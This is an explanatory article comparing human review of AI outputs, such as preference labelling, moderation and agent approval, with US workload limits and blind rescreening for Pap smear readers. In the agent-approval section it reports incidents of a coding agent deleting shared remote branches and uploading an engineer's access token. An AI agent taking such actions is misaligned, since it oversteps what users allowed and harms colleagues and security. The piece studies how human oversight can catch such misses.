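# Workload limits and blind rescreening for people who review AI outputs

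## What do human reviewers of AI outputs do, and what are workload limits and blind rescreening?

Human reviewers of AI outputs label, check or approve what an AI system has produced or proposes to do. Some compare a chatbot's answers so that a developer can train on their choices. Others decide whether AI-made posts may stay on a platform, or whether a program that acts on a computer may take its next step. Reviewers often handle large volumes of work, with few checks on what they miss.

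Medical laboratories have faced a similar problem for decades with the Pap smear, a screening test for cervical cancer. US federal rules (published in the eCFR) cap the slides one person may examine at 100 in 24 hours and require a second reading of at least a tenth of the cases the first reader called negative. The cap is a workload limit, meaning a maximum number of items one reviewer may examine in a set time. The second reading is called rescreening, and it is blind if the second reader knows neither the first reader's verdict nor what happened to the patient afterwards.

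### Three kinds of review work

In preference labelling, a person picks the better of two or more AI answers to the same request. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions. In a typical item, a participant had asked when to set aside time to finish a presentation due the next afternoon. Answer A proposed two work blocks that day and a run-through in the evening. Answer B gave clock times starting at noon, because the system held a note that this person works best around midday. The participant chose "A much better" on a five-point scale and gave no reason. The study used such choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people will prefer and that developers can use to adjust a chatbot's behaviour.

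A miss in this job means choosing the faulty answer, such as one with an invented fact in its fourth paragraph. The labeller faces no consequences, but the developer gets a slightly worse training signal and later users get a slightly worse model. Nobody is likely to trace the damage back to the labeller. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for this. People may legitimately prefer different answers, so an item typically has no true label. The finished model's performance is also a late and noisy measure of any one labeller's effort.

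Content decisions concern whether a post may stay up. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against moderation decisions by Instagram's owner, Meta, describes the case in *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*. Meta's automated detection flagged the post the next day, two users reported it, and one of them appealed, but no person reviewed it. The user who appealed told the Board that the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend, who had already closed her account. After the Board raised the case, Meta's specialists reviewed the video and left it up for adults only, but the Board overruled them.

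Here a miss is a post that breaks the rules and stays up, which harms the person depicted or the audience. In another case before the Oversight Board (2026), an AI-generated video of war damage in Haifa drew more than 700,000 views; six users had reported it, and nobody at Meta had reviewed it. A miss is discovered if somebody complains persistently enough, and even then the confirmation is a ruling. The Instagram case also involved two different failures. At first nobody reviewed the item, which no rule about careful reading can fix (a workload limit could even lengthen the queue). Later, specialists reviewed it and reached a decision that the Board rejected.

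Agent approval is the newest of these jobs. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps. The human reviewer allows or refuses a step before it happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts an example from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete the ones that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

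Approving that command is a miss, and it harms the colleagues who lose their work as well as the user. The colleagues will probably notice, because someone will look for a missing branch. Other misses can stay hidden for longer. For example, the same log records an agent uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Since August 2026, an automated check has approved most of these actions by default on Claude Code's individual and team plans, though Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

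### Reading a Pap smear

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix, placed on a glass slide and stained to show their structure. A cytotechnologist, a laboratory worker with a year or two of special training, searches it under a microscope for signs of cancer or its precursors. Bengtsson and Malm (2014) describe the routine in *Screening for Cervical Cancer Using Automated Analysis of PAP-Smears*. A slide typically holds a few hundred thousand cells. The cytotechnologist views it through a 10x lens in around 1,000 fields of view, and switches to a 40x lens when something looks suspicious, such as an enlarged or misshapen nucleus, too little cytoplasm around it, or coarse and uneven chromatin. This takes five to ten minutes on average. Screening 70 slides in a seven-hour day means viewing about three fields a second, and only a few cells on an abnormal slide may show signs of disease.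 Koss (1989), in *The Papanicolaou Test for Cervical Cancer Detection*, says that the cytotechnologist should mark every abnormality on the slide in ink and that a pathologist should review all abnormal smears.

Pap test screening resembles AI review because there are many items with few faults, and a normal verdict usually ends the inquiry. Koss put the share of smears with any abnormality at 10% at most. Cytotechnologists evaluate and report most negative Pap tests on their own (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2008, *Informatics applied to cytology*). A suspicious slide gets a second reader and may lead to a biopsy, while a slide that the first reader passed usually goes into storage. Similarly, an AI agent has to find another route or ask again if a person refuses its command, but an approved command runs and the reviewer moves on.

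### Counting misses

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 items, 20 of which are faulty. The reviewer catches 16 of the faulty items and wrongly flags 34 sound ones. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to slides, posts and commands.

| | Reviewer flags the item | Reviewer passes the item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly faulty | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Truly sound | 34 | 946 | 980 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

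Prevalence is the share of all items that are truly faulty, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of faulty items that the reviewer catches, here 16 in 20, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer passes as normal, here 4 in 20, or 20%. Pantanowitz and colleagues define the rate this way for Pap tests, and Anthropic uses the same measure for dangerous commands that get through. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of passed items that are faulty, which here is 4 in 950, or about 0.4%. With these figures, a laboratory would miss one abnormal slide in five even though 99.6% of its negative reports were correct.

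Plain accuracy is an even worse guide, because when faults are rare, someone who approves everything without looking can score higher than a careful reviewer. The reviewer in the table gets 962 items right, or 96.2%. Someone who approves everything gets all 980 sound items right and scores 98%, with a sensitivity of zero.

Approval rates have the same weakness. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would have that approval rate if 3% of the commands were bad, but so could a person who approves by habit and occasionally refuses at random. Anthropic reads the figure as a sign of reflexive clicking and notes that users reject 39% of the agent's plans. The difference is some evidence for that reading, though a plan may simply give people more to object to. Settling the question requires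 the false-negative rate, which depends on the four items in the table that nobody flagged.

### What the two safeguards are for

A workload limit is meant to prevent errors by leaving the reviewer enough attention and time for each item. A daily maximum mainly addresses tiredness, while an hourly maximum mainly addresses speed. Neither changes how often faults appear, so neither is an obvious remedy for the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare.

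Rescreening addresses errors after they occur, whatever their cause. People use it to catch missed items, measure reviewers' performance, and deter carelessness. These aims call for different designs, and a programme that serves one well can be nearly useless for another.

Rereading a random tenth of the passed items catches few of the first reader's misses. The 950 passed items contain four misses, so a sample of 95 will contain 0.4 on average. A second reader with the same 80% sensitivity would find about 0.3 of a miss per 1,000 items originally read. Rereading all 950 would find about three, but would nearly double the labour. The second reader's sensitivity is probably lower than 80%, because only 0.4% of the passed items are faulty, compared with 2% of the items the first reader saw. Finding a miss also helps fully only if it happens in time. US laboratories must finish the second reading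 of the selected cases before they report those results.

A reader's performance can be measured after the result has gone out, but this requires a large random sample. At a rate of 0.3 confirmed misses per 1,000 items, finding ten would take roughly 31,000 items. That is more than two and a half years of work for one cytotechnologist at 12,000 smears a year, which Koss thought a reasonable load. Koss also noted that a 10% re-read may correctly come back entirely negative and still show nothing about how well the laboratory performs.

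Rescreening deters careless reading when the reader cannot tell which items someone will check. Pantanowitz and colleagues also want the selection to be unpredictable to each cytotechnologist, but their purpose is to keep the sample random. Liu and colleagues model a labeller who either attends to an item or, in effect, flips a coin. The company cannot see which, so it inspects a sample and ties pay to the result. But re-reading is a weaker deterrent when faults are rare, because a sound item that the first reader passed unread looks exactly like one the reader examined with care.

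Seeded items, which are test items with known answers placed unmarked in the normal work, avoid this problem because the supervisor knows that a fault is there. Koss was unimpressed with them in cytology because planting slides took time and created false records, and because astute cytotechnologists learned to recognise the slides, so the method caught only the totally incompetent. He preferred retrospective review, in which the laboratory responds to a woman's abnormal smear by checking her earlier smears for anything it missed.

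Blind rescreening requires mixing some items that the first reader flagged with the items that the first reader passed. If the second reader's pile contains only passed items, the second reader already knows the first verdict on every one.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend similar measures for people who oversee AI agents: enforced breaks, shifts, rotation between tasks, planted errors and retrospective audits. The position paper draws on research into older kinds of automation and does not test this set of measures.

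### How an AI output differs from a slide

The most awkward difference is that reviewers can disagree about the right answer, even with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, and only 58.6%, not far above chance, for pairs where they had first called one answer slightly better. Agreement between people can be lower. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people judging the same pair of AI dialogues agreed in 47.4% of cases, or 65.1% with ties left out. A second reader who disagrees with a preference label therefore hasn't necessarily found a mistake. Reviewers also disagree about content decisions. In *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), a case about doctored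 footage of a health volunteer, Meta found no violation, and the Oversight Board overturned that decision in September 2026.

People also disagree about how to read slides. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* reports that published estimates of cytology's sensitivity range from about 30% to 87% and that the method's reproducibility is limited. But a laboratory can often compare a doubtful smear with a biopsy. Although biopsies are imperfect, preference labelling has no comparable check.

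Reviewing AI outputs is also far more varied than reading Pap smears. Screeners look for much the same thing on every slide, so 100 slides is a meaningful measure of workload even though some are harder than others. A hundred agent approvals might all be harmless file operations, or they might include a change to a live database, and a cap on the number of items would treat them all as equal. Mitchell and colleagues stress that the overseer must follow the agent's plan and earlier actions to judge a single step, and that the overseer is often also the user, trying to get something else done.

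Review errors also differ in how reversible they are. A missed lesion can kill, but there is usually time to find it. Koss estimated that at most one in ten precancerous lesions would progress to invasive cancer without treatment, the slide stays in storage, and the woman may well have another smear in two or three years. An agent's command can do its damage in seconds. Anthropic grades such harm from 0, for something like overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for company-wide and irreversible harm such as leaking all of a firm's source code. Near the top of that scale, a second review can prevent the harm only if it happens before the command runs, though a later review can still assess the approver. Errors on posts and labels fall in between. Meta can't undo 700,000 views by taking a video down, and a developer can easily discard a bad label only before it is used in training.

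Finally, AI products change within weeks, whereas cancerous cells look much as they did when Papanicolaou described them. A cytotechnologist's record from last year is therefore some evidence of how well they will do this year. When Anthropic published a comparison of its own automated approval system with OpenAI's in August 2026, it noted in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version the week before, which could change the results. Measurements of human reviewers have the same problem. A new model may make fewer or different errors, and a false-negative rate that took two and a half years to estimate would describe how well someone reviewed a product no longer in use.

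## What limits and rescreening does the law require of people who read Pap smears?

The US rules grew out of newspaper reports. The *Wall Street Journal* published two articles on Pap smears, which Koss dates to 2 November and 29 December 1987. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) quotes a headline from that November: "Cut-rate Pap mills process slides using screeners with incentive to rush." Ann Moriarty, a pathologist, told Paxton that before 1988 some cytotechnologists were paid by the case or had quotas of more than 200 slides a day. *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that some laboratories charged doctors as little as $1 per smear to win their orders for more expensive tests.

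Virginians learned from the coverage that their state had no law regulating private laboratories that read Pap smears, and legislators introduced five resolutions on the subject in 1988, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Clinical Laboratory Testing*. Witnesses at congressional hearings that year described overworked and unqualified staff, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1988). Congress also heard that many laboratories made people read slides at two to three times the recommended maximum, according to *Consumer Federation of America v. US Department of Health and Human Services* (Wald, 1996), a federal appeals court's opinion on a later challenge to the rules. Until 1988, federal regulation covered only laboratories paid by Medicare, the public health insurance programme, or those that handled samples sent across state lines.

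Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) in October 1988. The law covers every laboratory that tests human specimens. It required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to set a maximum number of slides each person could read. It also required standards for three kinds of rescreening: a random selection of slides that the first reader passed, a selection from high-risk patients, and all the earlier slides of any patient with a new abnormal result.

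### Where the number 100 came from

HHS had already proposed new laboratory rules in August 1988, and its notice in the Federal Register (1990) summarises the replies. Most people who commented on workload favoured a daily maximum, most often 80 to 100 slides. Most pathologists wanted each laboratory's technical supervisor, the pathologist in charge of cytology, to set the limits instead of the federal government. Cytotechnologists replied that supervisors already had this power, and that as a result people were reading too many slides and wrongly reporting some as negative.

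HHS's first limit, in March 1990, was 120 slides in 24 hours, no more than 80 of them new. The other 40 were for rereading colleagues' slides, quality control and tests of the reader's own skill. HHS justified the 80 by noting that commenters had suggested it most often. In explaining the limit, it cited no measurements of how many lesions people miss at different speeds.

The final rule, which the CDC (the federal public health agency) dates to 28 February 1992, set a single maximum of 100 slides, the top of the range that commenters had suggested. Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that the original numbers "were just decided upon without any scientific backing."

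The 1992 rule let people read more new slides in a day but lowered the maximum speed. Under the 1990 rule, a person could read all 120 slides in six hours, or 20 an hour. Since 1992, the 100 slides have had to take at least eight hours, which is 12.5 an hour, or 4.8 minutes each. That is still slightly faster than the average of five to ten minutes a slide that Bengtsson and Malm give.

### How the limit works

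The current rule is section 493.1274 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the eCFR reproduces. The 100 slides include other kinds of cell sample as well as Pap smears, although some thinly spread samples from elsewhere in the body count as half a slide. Anyone who reads for less than eight hours gets a proportionally smaller allowance:

maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8

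Someone who spends four hours at the microscope and four on other duties may therefore read at most 50 slides. This makes the rule a speed limit as well as a daily maximum. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspects laboratories, gave Paxton the extreme example of a laboratory that reads one slide a year and breaks the rule by reading it in four minutes. But the speed is averaged over the day, so someone could read the morning's slides quickly and make up for it by reading slowly after lunch. The rule also doesn't require breaks.

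The 100-slide limit applies to each person across all employers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities* requires cytotechnologists to document their hours and the number of slides they read each day, including slides for other employers. Laboratories must also keep records of both figures. Technical supervisors don't have to count slides that someone has already examined toward their own limit. The rule gives cytotechnologists no such exemption, so the colleagues' slides they reread count toward their 100.

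Each person must also have a personal limit, which may be lower than 100. The technical supervisor sets it based on the person's performance and reassesses it at least every six months (the 1990 rule had required this monthly). HHS reasoned in 1990 that people differ in ability and laboratories differ in how difficult their slides are.

The supervisor has two sources of evidence, but for Pap smears both provide little information about missed lesions. One is the second reading of a tenth of the cytotechnologist's negative cases. In the invented example from the previous section, that produced 0.3 confirmed misses per 1,000 slides, so a cytotechnologist who reads 6,000 slides in six months would have about two misses on record. It would be hard to justify a limit of 80 rather than 100 with so few misses. The other source is the supervisor's own reading of the slides the cytotechnologist flagged.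 Comparing their verdicts can show that the cytotechnologist raises too many false alarms or misjudges how serious a lesion is, but it can't reveal a lesion on a slide the cytotechnologist passed.

Perhaps for this reason, laboratories rarely set a personal limit below the legal maximum. Bredt estimated that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists have the maximum as their limit. This is one inspector's impression, but if it is roughly right, personal limits add little to the legal maximum.

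The rule also forbids laboratories from using the maximum as a performance target, but Moriarty worried that some would treat it as a quota. She had heard rumours of owners who told staff they couldn't leave until they had read the maximum, though she didn't know of anyone who did this.

### Second readings

The rule requires a technical supervisor, a cytology supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist to reread at least 10% of the Pap smear cases that cytotechnologists call negative. Negatives are exempt if a pathologist was the first to read them. The laboratory must choose the cases at random from its whole caseload and include some from women with a higher-than-average chance of developing cervical cancer.

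HHS included some high-risk cases in the 10% sample as a compromise. Many commenters supported rereading high-risk women's negative slides but objected to rereading all of them. They told HHS that doctors would not label their patients high-risk, and laboratories that mostly served high-risk women feared having to read a large part of their work twice. Including some of these cases makes the sample more likely to contain a miss, but it also makes the sample a worse measure of how often a reader misses lesions in ordinary work, unless the laboratory analyses the random cases separately.

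In the Federal Register, HHS predicted that rescreening would also lead to "more careful slide evaluation", and it wanted laboratories to tell the people reading slides how they were doing. A few commenters had proposed a sliding scale instead of the flat 10%, but HHS sided with the majority and gave no statistical argument for the figure.

The rule also requires the laboratory to look back at earlier smears. When a patient is found to have a high-grade squamous intraepithelial lesion (HSIL, an advanced precancerous change) or a cancer, the laboratory must re-examine all her normal or negative smears from the previous five years, if it still has them. If it finds a significant discrepancy that affects her current care, it must tell her doctor and issue an amended report. It doesn't have to do this for a discrepancy that makes no difference to her current care, though the discrepancy may matter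 a great deal for judging the person who read the slide. The laboratory must also count each year how many negatives it reclassified as abnormal after any second reading, and compare each reader's case reviews with its overall figures.

The rule doesn't require any of these readings to be blind. Laboratories don't have to mix flagged slides in with the negatives, as a blind second reading would require. In a five-year review, the patient's new diagnosis is the reason for looking at the old slides, so the reviewer will usually know about it, although a laboratory could choose to hide it.

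CLIA also required tests of individual skill, "to the extent practicable, under normal working conditions." HHS designed a test of ten slides in two hours, with 30% to 60% of them abnormal, compared with about 5% on an average working day. Two consumer groups argued in court that the pace was too slow to count as normal. HHS replied that abnormal slides take longer because the reader must classify them. The court found that this might have been an adequate reason, but HHS had offered it only after the lawsuit began, so it sent the rule back for a better explanation. The share of abnormal slides matters at least as much as speed, which was the lawsuit's main subject, because a person who overlooks lesions when they are rare could still do well on a test where they are six to twelve times as common as usual.

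### Why a machine raised the maximum to 200

In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a machine that scans each slide and selects 22 fields of view for the cytotechnologist to examine. If nothing in them looks abnormal, the cytotechnologist can report the slide as negative without seeing the rest. Otherwise the cytotechnologist does a full manual review of the slide, which has about 120 fields.

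The manufacturer's labelling, Cytyc's *ThinPrep Imaging System*, describes the trial behind the approval. Two cytotechnologists with 5 to 23 years of experience took part at each of four laboratories. The laboratories read slides from about 10,000 women in the usual way, then read the same slides with the machine after a 48-day gap. Three pathologists then decided the true diagnosis for every slide on which the two readings differed or both found something abnormal, and for a small sample of the rest.

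With the machine, sensitivity for any abnormality, including cells of uncertain significance, rose from 75.6% to 82.0%. The change ranged from a fall of 2.8 percentage points at one laboratory to a rise of 14.4 at another. For HSIL or worse, which matters most to patients, the difference was not statistically significant.

The trial is good evidence that the machine did no obvious harm to accuracy, but much weaker evidence for a limit of 200 slides a day. All eight cytotechnologists were faster with the machine, but their hours varied with scheduling, so Cytyc extrapolated each person's hourly rate to an eight-hour day. This assumes that people can keep up the same pace all day without missing more, and workload limits exist largely because that may be false. The FDA-approved labelling then set the maximum at 200 slides in no less than eight hours. A competing machine, approved about five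 years later, got a limit of 170 slides.

Cytyc also ran a smaller study of 33 slides that contained cancer cells. A pathologist reread the fields the machine selected, blind to the results of an earlier reading of the whole slides. So blind rereading was practical enough for a manufacturer's trial, though the federal rule doesn't require it in routine work.

### Counting machine-assisted slides

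The 200-slide limit left laboratories unsure how to count a slide that needed both kinds of reading. Some counted it as half a slide because the machine had helped, and others as a whole slide. Inspectors disagreed too. Those from the College of American Pathologists followed the labelling, while those from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that enforces CLIA, counted differently. In July 2010 the FDA settled the matter:

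- A slide on which the person reads only the selected fields counts as 0.5.
- A slide that gets the selected fields and then a full manual review counts as 1.5.

The total may not exceed 100 in an eight-hour day. If a cytotechnologist reads 100 slides with the machine and 20 of them need full review, the total is 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.5 = 70, so they may read more that day. If *r* is the share of slides that need full review, each slide counts as 0.5 + *r* on average, so a person can read at most 100 ÷ (0.5 + *r*) slides in the day.

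| Share needing full review | Average count per slide | Most slides in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 200 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 166 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 142 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 100 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 66 |

A person can therefore read 200 slides only on a day when none needs a second look. If more than half need one, using the machine reduces the number of slides the person may read.

Some people in the field thought 1.5 was too much. Bredt told Paxton that they saw it as a penalty for finding abnormalities, since someone who has read the selected fields already has a general impression of the slide. Bredt saw some merit in this. The count also creates a bad incentive near the end of a day's allowance, because a doubtful slide uses three times as much of that allowance if the cytotechnologist decides to look at all of it. But a full review takes extra time, and leaving it out of the count would encourage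 laboratories to expect it without scheduling time for it.

### Stricter limits in the states

States may set lower limits. California limits readers to 80 slides a day, and the limit also applies to laboratories outside the state that read slides from California. New York has had its own rules since 1988, according to Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993).

New York's current standard allows one person to read up to 80 gynecologic slides (mostly Pap smears) in 24 hours, or 100 slides of all kinds if no more than 80 are gynecologic. For someone who reads only gynecologic slides, a laboratory director may raise the limit to 96 based on that person's experience, accuracy and test results, but must notify the state. The limit of 96 is the same with or without machine assistance.

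The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), proposed in August, would raise the state's gynecologic limit from 80 to 100, the federal maximum, and delete the exception that allows 96. It would also replace the current standard's eight-hour workday with eight hours "spent examining slides", though the state already excludes breaks and other duties when it calculates a person's allowance. Several of its other provisions are already in force, including a review of each person's limit every six months, and every three months during the first year of using a machine.

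If New York adopts the change, experienced people who now need special permission to read 96 slides could read 100 without it. The state would also stop requiring people to demonstrate their accuracy before they take on more work. Under the federal rule, a supervisor can instead start with 100 and needs evidence to justify a lower number.

### What breaches look like

Many breaches are failures of record-keeping. *Summary Statement of Deficiencies* (2024), an inspection report, found that one laboratory had no proper procedures for setting personal workload limits, reassessing them or adjusting them for shorter workdays. *Statement of Deficiencies* (2019) found similar failures at another laboratory, which had also missed a more serious lesion in three of 34 earlier negatives. Neither report can show how common such problems are, or that workload caused the missed lesions.

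Bredt said that two kinds of laboratory exceed the limits. Some push their staff hard. Others have few slides but no good system for tracking them, and assume they are within the limits because nobody ever reads 100 in a day. Their forms show the number of slides, but someone has to calculate the allowance from the hours worked. Bredt told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory catch a breach itself, and that the results always came as a surprise when he did the calculation.

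The most serious penalties are rare. The CDC reported that regulators closed ten cytology laboratories as threats to public health between 1992 and 1994, fewer than 1% of those certified. In Bredt's experience, the usual remedy when someone exceeds a limit is to rescreen every slide that person read that day, and the laboratory can't pass its inspection until it submits evidence that this was done.

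## Do cytotechnologists miss more when they read more slides?

Cytotechnologists probably miss more when someone presses them to read faster, but the best-known experiment supports this less strongly than its published statistics suggest. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues reported that experiment in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging* (2010), when the federal maximum of 100 slides a day was 18 years old. They knew of no earlier study that had followed individual cytotechnologists as their pace rose.

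The study took place at a laboratory in Indianapolis where ten cytotechnologists read about 90,000 Pap smears a year, all with a machine that selects 22 fields of view on each slide. The laboratory picked three of them to take part because one read slowly, one at a medium pace and one fast. They had 2.5, 7.5 and 18.5 years of experience. Over eight weeks they read 9,667 slides and did no other work, not even the usual recheck of patient details, which took about a minute a slide. Colleagues outside the study reread every slide.

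For the first three weeks the readers worked at their usual speed. For the next three they read as fast as they felt they safely could. In the last two weeks the laboratory asked each of them to aim for about 15% more than their second-phase average, and stressed that this was an expectation and not a quota. The readers did not know at the start that the study had three phases, and nobody told them how to speed up.

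| | Phase 1, usual pace | Phase 3, fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full manual review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| False-negative fraction | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The false-negative fraction here is the number of misses the rereaders found divided by the number of abnormal findings. It rose from 11 of 291 in the first phase to 21 of 300 in the third. The P value for that rise was .08, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. The paper gives a P value below .001 for the fall in abnormal findings.

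Four days after the study ended, the three readers described how they had gone faster. They stopped glancing outside the edges of the 22 fields, though the laboratory encourages readers to do so. They also raised their threshold for calling a cell abnormal. A slightly odd nucleus would normally prompt them to review the whole slide, even if it was probably a harmless reaction to inflammation, but at the higher speeds they treated such changes as normal. They stopped showing difficult cases to colleagues because it took too long, and two of them used a timer to keep pace. Occasionally they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. Despite the laboratory's assurances, they had set themselves a quota. They said they thought less about the patients, felt guilty about it, and could not work at these speeds routinely.

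So at least part of the speed came from doing less of the job. Renshaw, Underwood and colleagues (2016) report in *Time consumed by microscopic and nonmicroscopic tasks in image‐assisted gynecologic screening* that a full manual review takes 2.6 minutes on average. The easiest way for a reader who is behind schedule to save time is to decide that a doubtful cell is probably fine.

### Checking the numbers

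The paper's counts of abnormal findings for the third phase are inconsistent. The table for individual readers lists 76, 82 and 109, which add up to 267, or 8.6% of the 3,107 slides read. The combined table gives 300 findings and a rate of 8.3%, but 300 is 9.7% of 3,107, and a rate of 8.3% would require about 3,600 slides. The figure of 3,107 is almost certainly right, because it brings the slides read in the three phases to the study's total of 9,667.

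How much the result weakens depends on which count is correct. With 267 findings, the same kind of test gives a P value of about .02 instead of less than .001, so the fall is still significant, but the evidence for it is much weaker. With 300 findings in 3,107 slides, the P value is about .33, and the fall could easily be due to chance. The lower count seems more likely because it comes from the individual readers' results and gives a percentage closer to the published one. However, it can't be entirely right either, because the combined table's counts for just three categories of abnormality add up to 268.

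The false-negative fraction has the same problem. With 267 as the base, it rises to 7.9% instead of 7.0%, and the P value drops to about .04. The number of misses per 1,000 slides read, which doesn't depend on the disputed figure, rose from 3.9 to 6.8, with a P value of about .14.

An earlier study had found that rereaders catch only about 30% of misses, so Elsheikh and colleagues also tripled the number of misses and reported a P value below .01. Rereaders do overlook many misses, but tripling the counts is not a valid correction, because it treats 32 observed misses as 96 and makes the sample look far more informative than it was.

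The fastest reader accounts for most of the fall in abnormal findings. That reader's rate fell from 11.7% to 8.5%, while the combined rate for the other two fell from 9.7% to 8.6%, a change that could easily be due to chance (P of about .25). The fastest reader's rate had already fallen to 8.2% in the second phase, when readers were told to go only as fast as felt safe. If that drop was real, the reader misjudged what speed was safe. The slowest reader's rate rose to 12.1% in the second phase, then fell to 9.8% in the third.

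Nearly all the lost findings were atypical squamous cells (ASC), the mildest category, in which the cells look odd but the reader can't say why. The laboratory tested the ASC cases for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes most cervical cancers, and the share that tested positive rose from 47.6% to 58.6%. In a presentation on this research, Elsheikh puts the rise under the heading "Missed Abnormals Were For Real", as a sign that the readers had raised their threshold and were reporting too few abnormalities.

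The threshold probably did rise. But HPV-positive ASC cases went from 89 (about 3.2% of slides) in the first phase to 102 (3.3%) in the third. If those counts are right, the findings that disappeared were almost all from women without the virus, who are at much lower risk. The readers reported 24 cases of HSIL, the advanced precancerous change, in each of those two phases. The experiment therefore doesn't show that faster reading missed more of the lesions that matter most, though there were too few cases to rule this out.

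The design has weaknesses too. The phases came in a fixed order, so the effect of speed is hard to separate from the effects of anything else that changed over the eight weeks, such as the mix of patients or the readers' patience. A final phase at the usual pace would have helped. The readers had only two weeks to get used to the fastest pace and received little feedback. They also knew that colleagues would reread every slide, which may have made them less careful than in ordinary work.

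The evidence that full manual reviews fell is much stronger. The fall is far too large to be due to chance, it occurred in all three readers, and it matches what they said they did.

### The same question in other laboratories

Levi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2010 with the competing FocalPoint machine, which selects ten fields instead of 22. Three other readers went from 76.7 to 114.1 slides a day over six weeks. According to Elsheikh, they cut their full reviews from 38% to 19% of slides, and their abnormal findings fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. The false-negative fraction, which in this study left out the mildest abnormalities, rose from 1% to 6.9%. (The slides call this an increase of 60%, but it is nearly sevenfold.)

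Abnormal findings fell more than in Indianapolis, and chance is a less likely explanation now that the fall has appeared in a second laboratory with a second machine. But both experiments ran their phases in a fixed order, they tested six people in total, and Elsheikh was an author of both studies.

Another approach is to compare laboratories that already work at different speeds. Elsheikh (2015) describes a review by Renshaw and colleagues of studies that compared the ThinPrep machine with reading by hand. Below 60 slides a day, workload made no difference to accuracy. Between 60 and 103 slides, readers consistently found more HSIL with the machine than without it, but above 103 they did not. When fast readers reported more ASC, they also reported less HSIL, which suggests that they were putting serious lesions in the vaguer category. The woman would still get a follow-up, so this is a milder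 error than passing the slide as normal. The studies differed in their patients, staff and definitions, and the exact figure of 103 probably reflects the workloads in those particular studies.

There is some evidence of a decline at much lower workloads. Ellis, Renshaw and Dudding (2012), in *Individual estimated sensitivity and workload for manual screening of SurePath gynecologic cytology*, followed 12 people for a year in a laboratory where everyone read by hand, at 8 to 35 slides a day. They used rapid prescreening, a quick look at the slides before the full reading, to estimate how much each reader missed. Estimated sensitivity was 98.3% in the lower half of workloads and 95.7% in the upper half, so the estimated miss rate was about two and a half times as high in the upper half (4.3% against 1.7%). Workloads were not assigned at random, so people who read more may have differed in other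 ways.

Deschenes, Renshaw and Auger (2008), in *Measuring the significance of workload on performance of cytotechnologists in gynecologic cytology*, used a similar method for eight months and found no effect of workload at the levels in the laboratory they studied. Sensitivity was no different in the busiest and quietest months, either for the group or for any individual. It varied far more between individuals than between those months, ranging from 79.2% to 99%, and years of experience did not explain the gap.

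Renshaw and Elsheikh (2011), in *Predicting screening sensitivity from workload in gynecologic cytology*, tried to combine such results into a rule. For reading by hand, they concluded that sensitivity starts to fall at workloads as low as 30 slides a day. For the ThinPrep machine they preferred to multiply the number of slides by the share that are abnormal, and put the turning point at about seven:

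slides per day × share abnormal = 7

The formula gives 70 slides a day at an abnormality rate of 10% and 140 at 5%. It makes sense as a measure of effort, because abnormal slides take longer and a laboratory with many of them can't work as fast as one with few. But Renshaw and Elsheikh expected readers to vary widely around it, so it is of little use for deciding how many slides a particular person can manage.

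### When a machine raises the pace

Several trials compared machine-assisted reading with reading by hand and recorded both accuracy and productivity. They show whether laboratories have managed to read faster without losing accuracy, but they can't isolate the effect of speed, because the reading method changed at the same time.

The strongest study is *MAVARIC*, a randomised trial in Manchester (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011). It tested the ThinPrep and FocalPoint machines and used biopsies to establish which women had precancerous lesions. Readers did not know whether a slide would be read only by hand or both ways. Machine-assisted reading was 60% to 80% more productive, but its sensitivity was 6.3 percentage points lower (8% in relative terms). Kitchener and colleagues concluded that introducing the machines was not justified.

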